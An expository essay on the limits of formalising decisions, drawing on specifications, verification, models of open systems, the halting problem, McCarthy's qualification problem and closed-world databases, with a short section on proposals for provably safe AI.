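# Limits of formalisation in medical, diplomatic and economic judgement

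## What it means to specify a correct answer in advance

Formalisation means stating a problem in fixed symbols and rules, so that a person or a machine can apply a procedure to it without further interpretation. Tax tables, the rules of chess and computer programs are products of it. Writers in philosophy, medicine, economics and computer science have argued that some decisions cannot be formalised. In their view, a doctor, a diplomat or a central banker sometimes faces a case whose right answer nobody could have written down beforehand, because the relevant facts, the possible outcomes or the standard of success become clear only when the case arises.

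Discussions of this claim often confuse whether anyone can formalise a decision completely with whether people make the decision better than a formal rule does. A lending formula with six inputs might leave out something that matters for one applicant in fifty and still make fewer mistakes than a loan officer who sees the whole file. So a proof that no one can fully formalise some decision would not show who, or what, should make it.

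### Specifications, input models and checkers

A specification states explicitly, in advance, what counts as a correct result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of phone users whose intention is to have an app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. A specification might require the app to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming number against it and block any match. Many different programs could meet these requirements. The entry takes from computer scientist Raymond Turner the idea that a specification has authority over the thing it specifies. If the app doesn't match the specification, the app is at fault, whereas if a descriptive model, such as a model of the weather, doesn't match what it describes, the fault lies with the model.

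Suppose a call centre rents a new number on Tuesday and the next update is due on Friday. The app lets the call through, exactly as specified, and the user is annoyed. Turner allows for this, since people revise specifications that turn out to misstate what the client wanted. Two software engineers, Kang and Shaw (2024), apply the same point to verification in *tl;dr*. Verification shows that a program is correct relative to a stated specification, but it cannot show that the specification captures what the client had in mind. They cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the code, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems.

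The input model lists the facts that a decision procedure takes in and the values each can have. For the call-blocking app, these facts are the incoming number and the current blacklist. The user cares about the caller's purpose, but that is not an input, so the app cannot respond to it, however well it is programmed.

A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, whether or not anyone knows the answer beforehand. Software testers call it a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that where nobody has automated the oracle, a human has to look at what the program did and decide whether it was right. An expert may be very good at recognising a correct result on sight without having a written test that somebody else could apply.

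### The answer, the procedure and the checker

"Specifying the answer in advance" can mean fixing the answer itself, a procedure that finds it, or a checker that recognises it. Sudoku illustrates the difference. The puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with digits already printed in some cells as clues. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, every column and each of nine smaller boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. Someone starting the puzzle does not know the answer and may have no method beyond guesswork, but already has a complete checker. A filled grid is correct if each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes holds nine different digits and the printed clues are still in place.

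Anyone with a complete checker and a finite list of candidates can look for a correct answer by testing every candidate. There are about 6.67 × 10²¹ filled sudoku grids, so a machine that tested a billion a second would need some 200,000 years. Ordinary sudoku programs instead fill one cell at a time, backtrack when they hit a contradiction, and finish in a fraction of a second.

A question about sudoku can stay open for years even when it is clear what would count as a correct answer. Enthusiasts had long conjectured that 17 is the smallest number of clues that can leave a puzzle with exactly one solution. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012) proved this in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* by designing an algorithm fast enough to search exhaustively for such a puzzle with 16 clues, and finding none. The proof did not change what would have counted as an answer, so "not specifiable in advance"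 has to mean more than "not yet known".

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, makes the difference between finding an answer and recognising one precise. In *The P versus NP Problem*, Cook (2022) uses a checking relation *R*(*w*, *y*), where *w* is an instance of a yes-or-no problem and *y* is a proposed answer. The problem belongs to the class NP if a reasonably short *y* satisfying *R* exists exactly when the correct answer for *w* is yes, and a computer can test *R* in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. One of his examples is the composite numbers, where *R*(*a*, *b*) holds when 1 < *b* < *a* and *b* divides *a*. A single division confirms that 7 is a factor of 91. Finding a factor of a very large number seems to be far harder, and a widely used encryption scheme depends on that difficulty.

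Cook then extends the idea beyond mathematics to designing aeroplane wings, building physical theories and composing music. Fast search would help there only to the extent that somebody could write an efficient test for recognising a good result. For the decisions that doctors and diplomats face, the lack of such a test is usually the main difficulty.

### A dose and a decision about dialysis

Both kinds of problem can come up with the same patient. Suppose the protocol for a drug that the kidneys clear is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, halved if the kidneys filter less than 30 millilitres a minute. A woman who weighs 60 kilograms and has a filtration rate of 25 gets 150 milligrams. Nobody had that answer before she arrived, but the procedure already existed, it needs only her weight and filtration rate, and the result can be checked by repeating the calculation. The protocol could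 still be a bad one, because it leaves out the other medicines she takes and whoever wrote it had to judge that 5 milligrams was the right multiplier for people like her. The dose is correct relative to the protocol, but judging whether the protocol suits its real purpose, which is called validation, is a separate task.

Suppose now that the patient is 84 and frail, and her kidneys are close to failing. She has to decide whether to start dialysis, which would mean several sessions a week attached to a machine that cleans her blood. Her doctors could write a rule for this too, such as "start when filtration falls below 10", and it would give an answer every time. But they would have no way to check the answer that anyone could accept as complete. Dialysis might give her more time but use up much of it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what she wants the time for, and she may not know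 until she has tried dialysis.

### Three reasons for the claim

People who think such decisions escape specification give three reasons, often in one breath: nobody can list all the relevant facts beforehand, nobody can foresee all the possible outcomes, and the standard of success is still open at the time of writing the rule. The usual formula for a rational choice helps to separate them. A decision-maker who has the facts *x* picks the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

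$$\sum_{s \in S} p(s \mid x)\,u(a,s)$$

*S* is the state space, the set of possibilities that the model distinguishes. *p*(*s* | *x*) is the probability of possibility *s* given the facts *x*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good the result would be if the decision-maker took action *a* and *s* were true. If nobody can list some of the facts, *x* is incomplete. An unforeseen outcome is missing from *S*. If the standard of success is unsettled, *u* has no definite values.

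Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, drew up a similar list of conditions in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He calls a problem well structured to the extent that it meets them. There should be a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way of applying it. The solver should be able to represent every state of the problem, and everything it could learn about the problem, in a space of possibilities. If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver should be able to predict the effects of its actions with complete accuracy. Designing a house from scratch meets none of these conditions. The architect has no test of a good design at the outset, the conceivable materials range from field stone to ice, and the finished building behaves in ways that no drawing predicted. One of Simon's examples is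 the Seagram Building, whose colour changed in the air of New York.

A house fails on all these counts at once, but the reasons are independent, and simpler cases show them separately. A mechanic with a car that will not start knows what success would be and knows that the engine will either run or not, but could never list beforehand every possible cause, such as a mouse nest in the air intake. A firm that takes a ten-year lease on a warehouse may know everything about the building and care only about profit, and still have failed to account for an industry that nobody has invented yet. Two heirs who have to divide ten objects can list all 1,024 ways of doing it, but they have not agreed whether a fair division should go by money value, by need, or by who nursed their mother. Without that agreement, they have no checker for the divisions on their list.

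Each of these independent reasons needs its own evidence, because evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. Kang and Shaw describe the accident of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in 1993, with two deaths and 56 injuries. The software that controlled the thrust reversers used wheel speed above a certain threshold as a sign that the plane was on the ground, but the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. This is good evidence that the designers failed to allow for a relevant fact, but much weaker evidence that they could not have allowed for it, because wet runways were familiar in 1993 and an engineer who has read about the accident can add the missing condition. Anyone who argues that the relevant facts cannot all be listed has to show that such repairs never end, or come too late for the case at hand. They also have to show that the missing facts would change the answer,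 since a dosing rule is no worse for omitting the patient's eye colour. The accident provides no evidence of a problem with specifying the standard of success, because everybody agreed that the plane should stop.

### Complexity, risk and the absence of a right answer

A problem can be very complex and still have a correct answer that can be specified in advance. Simon notes that the "best move" in chess, a very complex game, is well defined in principle, and that programs use approximate scores only because the exact calculation is impractical. Practicable computation is a separate condition on his list. *Complex Cognition* (2026), a paper on software for visual data analysis, likewise says that well-structured problems, which have clear starting conditions and clear goals, can be difficult. Sudoku is an example. In *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application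 to Puzzles*, Yato and Seta (2003) proved that the puzzle, under its older name of Number Place, is NP-complete when the grid can grow beyond nine by nine, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a computer of unlimited speed. It would finish off chess and every sudoku. It would make no headway with the heirs' ten objects until somebody had written down what a fair division is. (Undecidable problems, which no program can solve in general at any speed, are different again: some of them have an exact statement and lack only a procedure.)

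The claim does not cover risk with known odds, where the correct decision can be worked out in advance even though the outcome can't be predicted. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a bet on a single number pays 35 to 1. A gambler can calculate before the spin that each euro bet loses 1/37 of a euro on average, or about 2.7 cents, so the right choice for someone who only wants money is not to bet. Here *x*, *S*, *p* and *u* all have definite values. A medical choice with good trial data and an agreed goal can come close to this.

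The claim about judgement can also be confused with the view that no correct answer exists. A problem can be completely specified and have no right answer, or many. A sudoku with a misprint that puts two 5s in one row has no solution, and its checker correctly rejects every attempt. McGuire and colleagues showed that a grid with 16 clues never has exactly one solution; if it has any, it has several, and the checker accepts each of them. The claim about judgement is instead that some answers are better than others once the case has arisen, and people can give reasons for them, but nobody could have written the test beforehand.

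An open standard and an absent answer are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose the heirs agree that six years of nursing count for more than money. They may have found out what was fair, or they may only have stopped arguing. Someone who says that the standard was open before they agreed, but that their division was still the right one, needs to explain what made it right. The argument from open standards depends on that explanation.

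### Writing the specification on the way

Simon himself thought all this implied little about what machines can do. He denied that there is any real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and he saw no reason to expect that artificial intelligence would need unknown kinds of methods for the ill-structured ones. His architect works on one part of the house at a time. When thinking about the heating, the architect recalls a temperature to maintain (70 degrees Fahrenheit), the coldest weather to expect and a choice of fuels, and the problem is about as definite as a textbook exercise until another component comes up. A robot in a real room can do much the same, using observation instead of memory. Whenever the room turns out to be different from its internal map, it corrects the map and solves the corrected problem.

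*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) states that a human has usually simplified an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one before the computer starts. This describes past practice and does not prove that a machine could not do the simplifying.

The claim is still literally true on Simon's account, since the requirements for the house were not written down before the work began. But his argument undermines the inference from "nobody can specify this in advance" to "no machine can do it". Simon acknowledges that the architect may not notice when a later choice breaks a requirement that an earlier one had met, and that some requirements that ought to have applied never come to mind. The architect has no equivalent of the sudoku's 27 checks to catch such omissions, and may discover them only in the finished building.

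## Closed and open systems, and what verification can establish

Sudoku's 27 checks settle whether a grid is correct because nothing outside the grid matters. The puzzle is a closed system, and we can prove things about it because all its components and influences are known. A house is an open system. Influences that nobody listed can affect it, and the architect knows some of its parts only roughly. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can show a model of an open system to be true, however well it fits the data.

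Oreskes and colleagues were writing about computer models of groundwater, rock chemistry and climate, which governments had begun to use for policy. The United States was considering Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for burying nuclear waste, and its Department of Energy defined validating a model as determining that it "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues thought no model could pass this test. By "verify" they mean showing that something is true. This is a stricter standard than verification in computing, which is always relative to a specification. They accept that the mathematics inside a model may be verifiable, as an algorithm may be.

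### Staying home if it rains

Oreskes and colleagues' first premise is that people can demonstrate the truth of a statement only within a closed system. In their example, someone promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains the next day. It rains, but a colleague calls round and finds nobody in. The colleague concludes that the statement was false, but later hears that the speaker's mother had died. They call the statement incomplete rather than false, because it depended on an unstated condition, "other things being equal".

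In the same example, the colleague could call round, find the speaker at home with the paper, and conclude that it must be raining. But it may be a beautiful day, and the speaker may have decided that the paper was more important. The colleague has inferred *p* from "if *p* then *q*" and "*q*", a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. In a test of a model, *p* is "the model is true" and *q* is "the data match the prediction". A true model should produce a match, but a false one can too.

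If *p* entails *q*, then *q* follows from *p* in an open system as well as a closed one, although Oreskes and colleagues present the first half of the example as if it followed only in a closed one. The premise that the speaker will stay home if it rains is uncertain, because a death, a burst pipe or an urgent phone call could each make it false, and nobody can rule out every such event. The paper's conclusion still holds, but as a point about what people can know, and knowledge comes in degrees. If the speaker has stayed home on the last fifty rainy days, that is good evidence, though not proof, that they will do so on the next.

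### Why a model of groundwater stays open

The other premises concern what goes into a model of nature. A groundwater model divides the rock into blocks that may be metres or kilometres across, and it requires a value for how easily water passes through each one. Geologists usually measure this on much smaller pieces of rock and have to guess how the results scale up. Drilling more holes helps only up to a point, because closely spaced holes change the way the water flows, and geologists would have to mine out the rock to know it perfectly.

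The measurements themselves depend on inference. No single thermometer can measure the Earth's average temperature, for example. Geochemists often assume that minerals have reached equilibrium with the water around them because they lack data on reaction rates, even though many rocks show signs of disequilibrium.

Such additional assumptions are called auxiliary hypotheses, and they make a failed test hard to interpret. In a later chapter, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes gives the example of Copernicus. If the Earth goes round the sun, the stars should seem to shift position between summer and winter. Astronomers looked for the shift, found none, and many of them rejected the theory. The theory was right about the Earth's motion, but they had wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough, and their instruments good enough, for the shift to be visible.

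A successful test has a different problem, which is that several models can fit the same data. Take a simple aquifer fed by rain, with fixed water levels at its edges. The levels in between depend on the rate at which rain soaks in divided by the conductivity of the rock, *K*. A modeller who doubles both numbers gets exactly the same water levels, and so no record of those levels can show which pair is right. But the speed at which a pollutant travels with the water is

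$$v = \frac{K\,i}{n}$$

where *i* is the slope of the water level and *n* is the fraction of the rock that consists of connected pores. Since *i* and *n* are the same in both models, the second one moves the pollutant twice as fast. One model has it reaching a village well in 100 years and the other in 50. Oreskes and colleagues add that two errors can cancel each other out, so that a faulty model looks correct and the modeller has no way of noticing.

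Hydrologists had tried to guard against this by splitting their data. They adjusted the model until it matched the first part, then compared it with the second part and called this step verification. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the second comparison usually fails and the modellers adjust the model again, so the second part of the data is also used for tuning. They also cite a review of five studies that checked earlier groundwater predictions against what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misconceived the system or because conditions had changed in ways they did not anticipate. Five studies are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that a good fit with past data is weak evidence that a model will predict accurately.

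Adding detail doesn't close a model either. Oreskes distinguishes openness in how modellers frame the problem, in how well their equations describe nature, and in how well their numbers represent the real quantities. Each added factor raises the questions about equations and numbers again. She cites an analysis of ecological models in which adding variables reduced the bias from any single one, but measurement errors accumulated and made the overall prediction less certain.

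On this account, data can confirm a model, which means making it more probable that the model is free of serious flaws. Confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful tests, but it never amounts to certainty.

### Closure in the world and in the description

The philosopher Roy Bhaskar had already described closure in the 1970s as a condition of the world, not of our descriptions of it. In his view, the same cause regularly produces the same effect only if the system is isolated from outside influence and the things inside it keep a constant internal structure. Scientists work hard to create these conditions in laboratories, and they are rare elsewhere.

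A patient on morphine shows why Bhaskar needed the second condition. After some weeks the same dose may relieve less of her pain, even if nothing around her has changed, because her body has adapted to the drug. People also fail this condition whenever they learn something, as when a negotiator who has been deceived once responds differently to the next offer.

Proof requires a complete description of the system as well as Bhaskar's two conditions, a requirement that Oreskes and colleagues emphasise. A sealed flask of a stable but unidentified liquid may satisfy both conditions, but nobody could prove what would happen on heating it, because nobody knows what the liquid is. A card game comes close to meeting all these requirements, since the players know every card in the deck, but Oreskes points out that the odds are right only if the dealer is honest.

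### Proofs about programs

Software seems a better candidate for proof than groundwater, because a program is written in a language whose rules people made. McCarthy (1989), in *The very idea of program verification*, traces the practice back to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct. A bitter argument broke out in the late 1980s over whether such a proof establishes anything about a real machine.

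The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that people can prove things about algorithms because they are logical structures, but that programs are causal models of those structures and belong to the physical world, so a proof could never guarantee how a program would perform. Ten computer scientists, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification*. They thought he had attacked a claim to absolute certainty that nobody in the field made, and had overlooked a large body of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that well-known computer scientists had made that claim. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive.

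Despite the insults, the two sides largely agreed on the main point. Neither believed that a proof about a program's text guarantees that the hardware running it will work. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that Fetzer's impossibility claim is false even for programs that run on hardware. If the specification is a statement that is true whatever happens, any program trivially satisfies it. This refutes the unqualified claim, although such a specification is useless. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that proof makes testing unnecessary.

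Three years before Fetzer, Smith (1985) gave a more useful account of what a proof leaves out. *The Limits of Correctness* begins with the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which reported a large Soviet attack on 5 October 1960. The designers had not foreseen that the rising moon would reflect the radar signals. The officials who met to assess the threat knew that the system was new, that tensions were not especially high and that the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. They decided that an attack was very unlikely.

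Smith argues that every program relies on a model of the world. To administer a drug by computer, for example, somebody has to decide that the rate of absorption depends on weight, or on weight, age and sex, and ignore everything else about the patient. The program and its specification both use this model. A proof of correctness shows that the two are consistent with each other, so Smith would rather call it a proof of "relative consistency". It doesn't compare the model with the world, and neither does a simulation, which uses the same model. Smith therefore sees no reason to think that proving the Thule software correct in 1960 would have brought the moon to anyone's attention.

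Smith also gives an arithmetical example of the gap Kang and Shaw describe between a specification and what its writer wanted. Suppose a program has to take a number *C* and produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves that it does, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then adds that neither answer may be 1, and gets −1 and −14. Cook's definition of the composite numbers rules out both answers by requiring 1 < *b* < *a*, so this specification is easy to repair once somebody sees the bad answer. Smith thinks a refrigerator is harder to specify. A buyer might specify its temperature, volume, price and power consumption, but forget to say that it must not fling projectiles at whoever opens the door.

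Smith does not think the Thule story shows that people escape the limit, since people also reason with partial models. In another incident, an operator mounted a training tape of a Soviet attack on a computer that was then accidentally switched into service, and for some tense moments the simulation was mistaken for a real attack. The officials assessing the Thule alarm had the advantage that they could bring in a fact about Khrushchev's travels that nobody had listed as an input, but one success doesn't show how often people bring in the right fact.

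### Bugs in formally verified systems

If Smith is right, failures in verified software should cluster in the parts the proof does not cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined this for three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers so that it can keep running if one crashes, and the computers follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. All three systems came with computer-checked proofs.

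The researchers found 16 bugs. They read the code and the specifications, compared the systems with one another, and tested them with a tool that simulated faults by duplicating and reordering network messages, interrupting writes to disk and producing spurious errors.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The code relied on one read from the network returning a whole request; a partial read crashed the server |
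| Verification tools | 3 | If the theorem prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | A test meant to catch inconsistent data checked a condition that was always true |
| Protocol | 0 | None, although the researchers searched for more than eight months |

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Its software included a feature that stopped the system from carrying out the same request twice, which matters if the request is to pay somebody 100 euros. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover this and did not think it had to. Both sides could inspect the same formal specification but disagreed about whether it was wrong.

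Paulson says the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code. One of the eleven bugs in the connecting layer complicates this a little. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, another server ran out of a certain kind of memory and crashed. The function that used up the memory had been generated from verified code. The proof contained no mistakes, but it did not cover memory use.

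For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Three prototypes are also a small sample, and the study deliberately left out faults in operating systems and hardware. But these protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so the absence of protocol bugs in the prototypes is impressive and suggests that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

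The bugs at the boundary are weaker evidence that some conditions cannot be listed beforehand. Networks were already known to duplicate messages, just as runways were known to get wet. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Their study shows that careful engineers rely on false assumptions, but somebody could have written down and tested most of them.

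Later descriptions of good practice combine proof with testing. Paulson reports that the developers of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, still test the assumptions behind the proof, the unverified configurations, the timing, and whether the interface is what they intended. *finding bugs in raft implementations*, a 2026 post by the software-testing company Antithesis, recommends formal verification for confirming that a core design is sound, but warns that the finished code will be only as solid as the assumptions of whoever writes it, whether a person or a language model. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the findings of Fonseca and colleagues support it. How far proof is worth the expense is less settled. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) report considerable disagreement about whether it is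 practical beyond a few costly projects on which lives depend.

### A limit inside closed systems

Undecidability is a different limit from these, though it is sometimes cited alongside them. The best-known case is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. No procedure can do this for every program. The proof is short, and pron gives a version of it in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*.

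Suppose there were a procedure, *H*, that takes any program *M* and input *x* and returns TRUE if *M* stops on *x* and FALSE if it does not. A programmer could then use *H* to write another program, *G*, which takes the text of a program *y* and computes *H*(*y*, *y*), that is, whether *y* stops when given its own text as input. *G* stops if the result is FALSE and loops forever if it is TRUE. So when *G* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *H*(*G*, *G*) is TRUE and stops if *H*(*G*, *G*) is FALSE. *H* is wrong in both cases, so no such *H* can exist.

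This argument does not depend on missing information. The programs are complete texts, their rules are known, and no unforeseen outside event affects them. Groundwater models are limited by what people do not know about the rock, and more knowledge would reduce that limit, whereas no further fact-finding would produce *H*.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Engineers can still prove that a particular program stops, or write only programs for which they can prove it. The kidney protocol from the previous section obviously stops, so any fault in it is unrelated to the halting problem.

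### Bridges, aircraft and adequacy for a purpose

Oreskes and colleagues accept that their argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, not only to models of rock. They don't conclude that nobody should rely on a model of an open system. That conclusion would go too far, since bridges and aircraft are also open systems and people trust their lives to them every day. Because the argument is so general, it can't be used to distinguish a sound bridge from a dubious waste site. It also gives no reason to prefer a doctor's opinion to a formula, since the doctor's beliefs about the patient can't be proved either.

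Engineers manage without proof partly by leaving margins. An engineer who expects loads of 40 tonnes and builds a bridge for 100 has allowed for heavier lorries, weaker steel and some calculation errors without having to list them all. But a margin protects only against influences that act through the quantity the engineer has allowed for. Extra strength on opening day is little help if road salt keeps corroding the steel and nobody inspects it.

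Repetition also helps. Oreskes observes that successful prediction in science has mostly involved short, repetitive processes with a few measurable variables, and that even there it usually came after people had corrected earlier failures. Aircraft have some of these advantages. An airliner makes thousands of flights, and after an accident like the one in 1993 the designers can add the missing condition. A store for nuclear waste has to work the first time, over a period in which the geology may change. Smith similarly distinguishes between fields, regarding blood infections and warehouse stocks as more regular than negotiations in a conflict. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that how much openness matters should be settled field by field.

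In the most direct reply to the demand for truth, the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, which it can be even if much of it is false. The two groundwater models above predict that the pollutant will reach the well in 50 years and 100 years. If the village wants to know whether the water will be safe for the next ten years, either model is adequate, because both predict a much later arrival. If it is planning for 75 years, the models give opposite answers, and neither is adequate until somebody finds out more about the rock.

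Oreskes and colleagues had already answered a similar argument in 1994. Scientists working on the waste repository had proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Another hydrologist had suggested that when the data could not support a performance criterion, it could be relaxed to something more plausible but still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues asked who would decide what was acceptable.

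This is a good objection to letting modellers decide for themselves what counts as adequate, but not to looking for adequacy, because the village can plan for ten years with a model that may be wrong by a factor of two. Adequacy is still a claim about an open system, so evidence can only confirm it. But it is a much weaker claim than saying the model is true, and there is often enough evidence to act on. Someone also has to state the model's purpose. Where the purpose is in dispute, as it may be for the woman deciding about dialysis, people can't yet say what a model would have to be adequate for.

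Oreskes and colleagues quote a group of hydrologists who "do not want certainty" and would settle for engineering confidence. They commend the hydrologists' honesty, and remark that the public would react very differently to such a statement than to an announcement that the model had been verified.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes controlling artificial intelligence with a system of three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. In Smith's terms, the proof compares the program with the model, so whether its guarantee holds in practice depends on how well the model matches the world.

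Andrew Dickson, a critic of provable safety, objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to build such a model. Steve Omohundro, who advocates provable safety, answered that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary human experience. He added that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, with design rules based on long experiment. Others replied that these models are approximations made for particular uses, and that engineers often overbuild to damp the effects they cannot model.

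Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, they would not close the system. Groundwater flow follows undisputed physics, but models of it are still open because nobody knows the rock in every place. A complete set of laws doesn't include the present state of the world, which is also needed to predict anything.

Omohundro's argument about undecidability is stronger. Critics had pointed out that no general method can verify every program, and he answered that engineers don't need one because they can design systems to be verifiable from the start. His goal is to build infrastructure that resists attack, which is narrower than proving that an AI will behave well. An example is hardware that provably does not leak its cryptographic keys to any adversary in a specified class.

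Such a proof would be worth having, provided that people remember it applies only to the specified class. If the designers did not consider that an attacker might read the key from small changes in the chip's power consumption, the proof would not cover that attack. A proof that a program will never harm anything elsewhere would be far harder to get, because someone would first have to specify every kind of harm.

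Omohundro expects AI systems to make proofs fast and cheap. This would remove much of the expense that has limited verification to a few projects, and people could accept a design from a machine they do not trust, as long as they could check the proof. Cheaper proofs would help less with the world model, which people can only test against the world. In the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, most of the bugs were at the interface with the network and the disk, and cheaper proofs of the protocols would not have removed them.

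## Whether the relevant facts can be listed beforehand

A world model contains only the facts that somebody thought to include. Engineers could repair most of the omissions that Fonseca and colleagues found once they had noticed them, but some writers hold that for ordinary actions the repairs would never end. Their claim is about facts of the case in hand, such as whether a boat leaks or a patient is allergic to penicillin. (Outcomes that nobody has conceived of raise separate problems for decision theory.)

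### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted to write common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic, from which a program could deduce what to do. *Circumscription*, his 1980 paper, describes the difficulty of stating the conditions for crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can go on adding conditions, and the program would have to establish every one of them before it could conclude that the boat will do. The list of preconditions for an ordinary action has no natural end, which is known as the qualification problem.

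McCarthy illustrates the difficulty of listing the relevant facts beforehand with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Saul Amarel had reduced the puzzle to three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. This gives 32 combinations. A solver has to get from 331 to 000, which takes eleven crossings. McCarthy imagines someone who hears the puzzle in English and proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. Nothing in the text excludes a bridge. If the questioner forbids bridges, the person suggests a helicopter, and on hearing the official solution, objects that the boat might leak. The person has made no logical mistake, because Amarel's 32 combinations do not follow from the English text.

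The frame problem, which McCarthy also helped to identify, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Nobody who states the puzzle mentions that rowing across the river leaves the boat's capacity the same, but a program reasoning in logic needs an explicit statement of this. With 10 actions and 50 facts, a programmer might have to write as many as 500 such statements. That is tedious, but the programmer can count them because the actions and facts are already listed, whereas the qualification problem concerns conditions that nobody has listed yet. Many philosophers use "frame problem" more broadly, for the whole difficulty of telling what is relevant, which includes the qualification problem.

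### Conclusions that a program can withdraw

McCarthy's solution was to stop listing the obstacles. The program gets the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. Let *P*(*x*) mean that *x* prevents the use of the boat, and let *A*(*P*) stand for the known facts. For any condition Φ, the program may assume

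$$\bigl[A(\Phi)\wedge\forall x\,(\Phi(x)\rightarrow P(x))\bigr]\rightarrow\forall x\,(P(x)\rightarrow\Phi(x))$$

In words, if the facts would still hold with Φ in place of *P*, and everything that meets Φ is an obstacle, then there are no other obstacles. If the known facts don't imply any obstacle, Φ can be a condition that nothing meets, and the formula then implies that nothing prevents the crossing. If somebody adds that the boat has a leak and that the leak prevents its use, the empty condition no longer fits the facts, and the program has to withdraw its conclusion. This never happens in ordinary logic, where whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Logicians therefore call reasoning like McCarthy's nonmonotonic.

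This is a good answer to the complaint that the list never ends, because the program can act on an unfinished list and a programmer can add exceptions one at a time without rewriting the rule. But the program withdraws its conclusion only if it receives information about the leak, which may come too late if the boat is already midstream. McCarthy recognised this problem, observing that people solving a puzzle can assume there is no bridge unless the text implies one, but on a real river bank they should treat "no bridge" as a hypothesis. A cautious program might look for more facts before acting.

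### What a database leaves out

Databases often treat a statement as false by default if it is not recorded and does not follow from what is recorded. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this the closed-world assumption. In his example, an airline's records have no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so he concludes that it does not fly that route. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the matter unknown.

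Reiter also describes a table of four teachers and three students that records four of the twelve possible pairings. If a user asks which teachers do not teach student B, the closed-world answer is the two teachers who have no entry with B. Under the open-world assumption, the table doesn't establish that any teacher does not teach B, and someone would have to enter the eight negative facts to get the expected answer. Negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so Reiter considers the closed-world assumption reasonable for most applications. He states that it presupposes total knowledge of the domain.

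A hospital's allergy table shows what can go wrong when that knowledge is missing:

| Patient | Substance | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Penicillin | Rash |
| Brown | Latex | Swelling |

Suppose Clark arrives unconscious with pneumonia at a hospital where a program follows the rule "give penicillin unless the patient is allergic to it". Penicillin once nearly killed her, but only another hospital has the record. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats her as not allergic because it has no record of an allergy, and it recommends the drug. Under the open-world assumption, it treats her allergy status as unknown, so the doctor can choose another antibiotic or phone her family. The drawback is that almost every other patient's allergy status is unknown too. Nurses can reduce this problem by recording "asked, none known" when a patient reports no allergy, instead of leaving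 the field blank.

The assumption suits an airline because the airline decides which flights exist. A hospital doesn't decide who is allergic.

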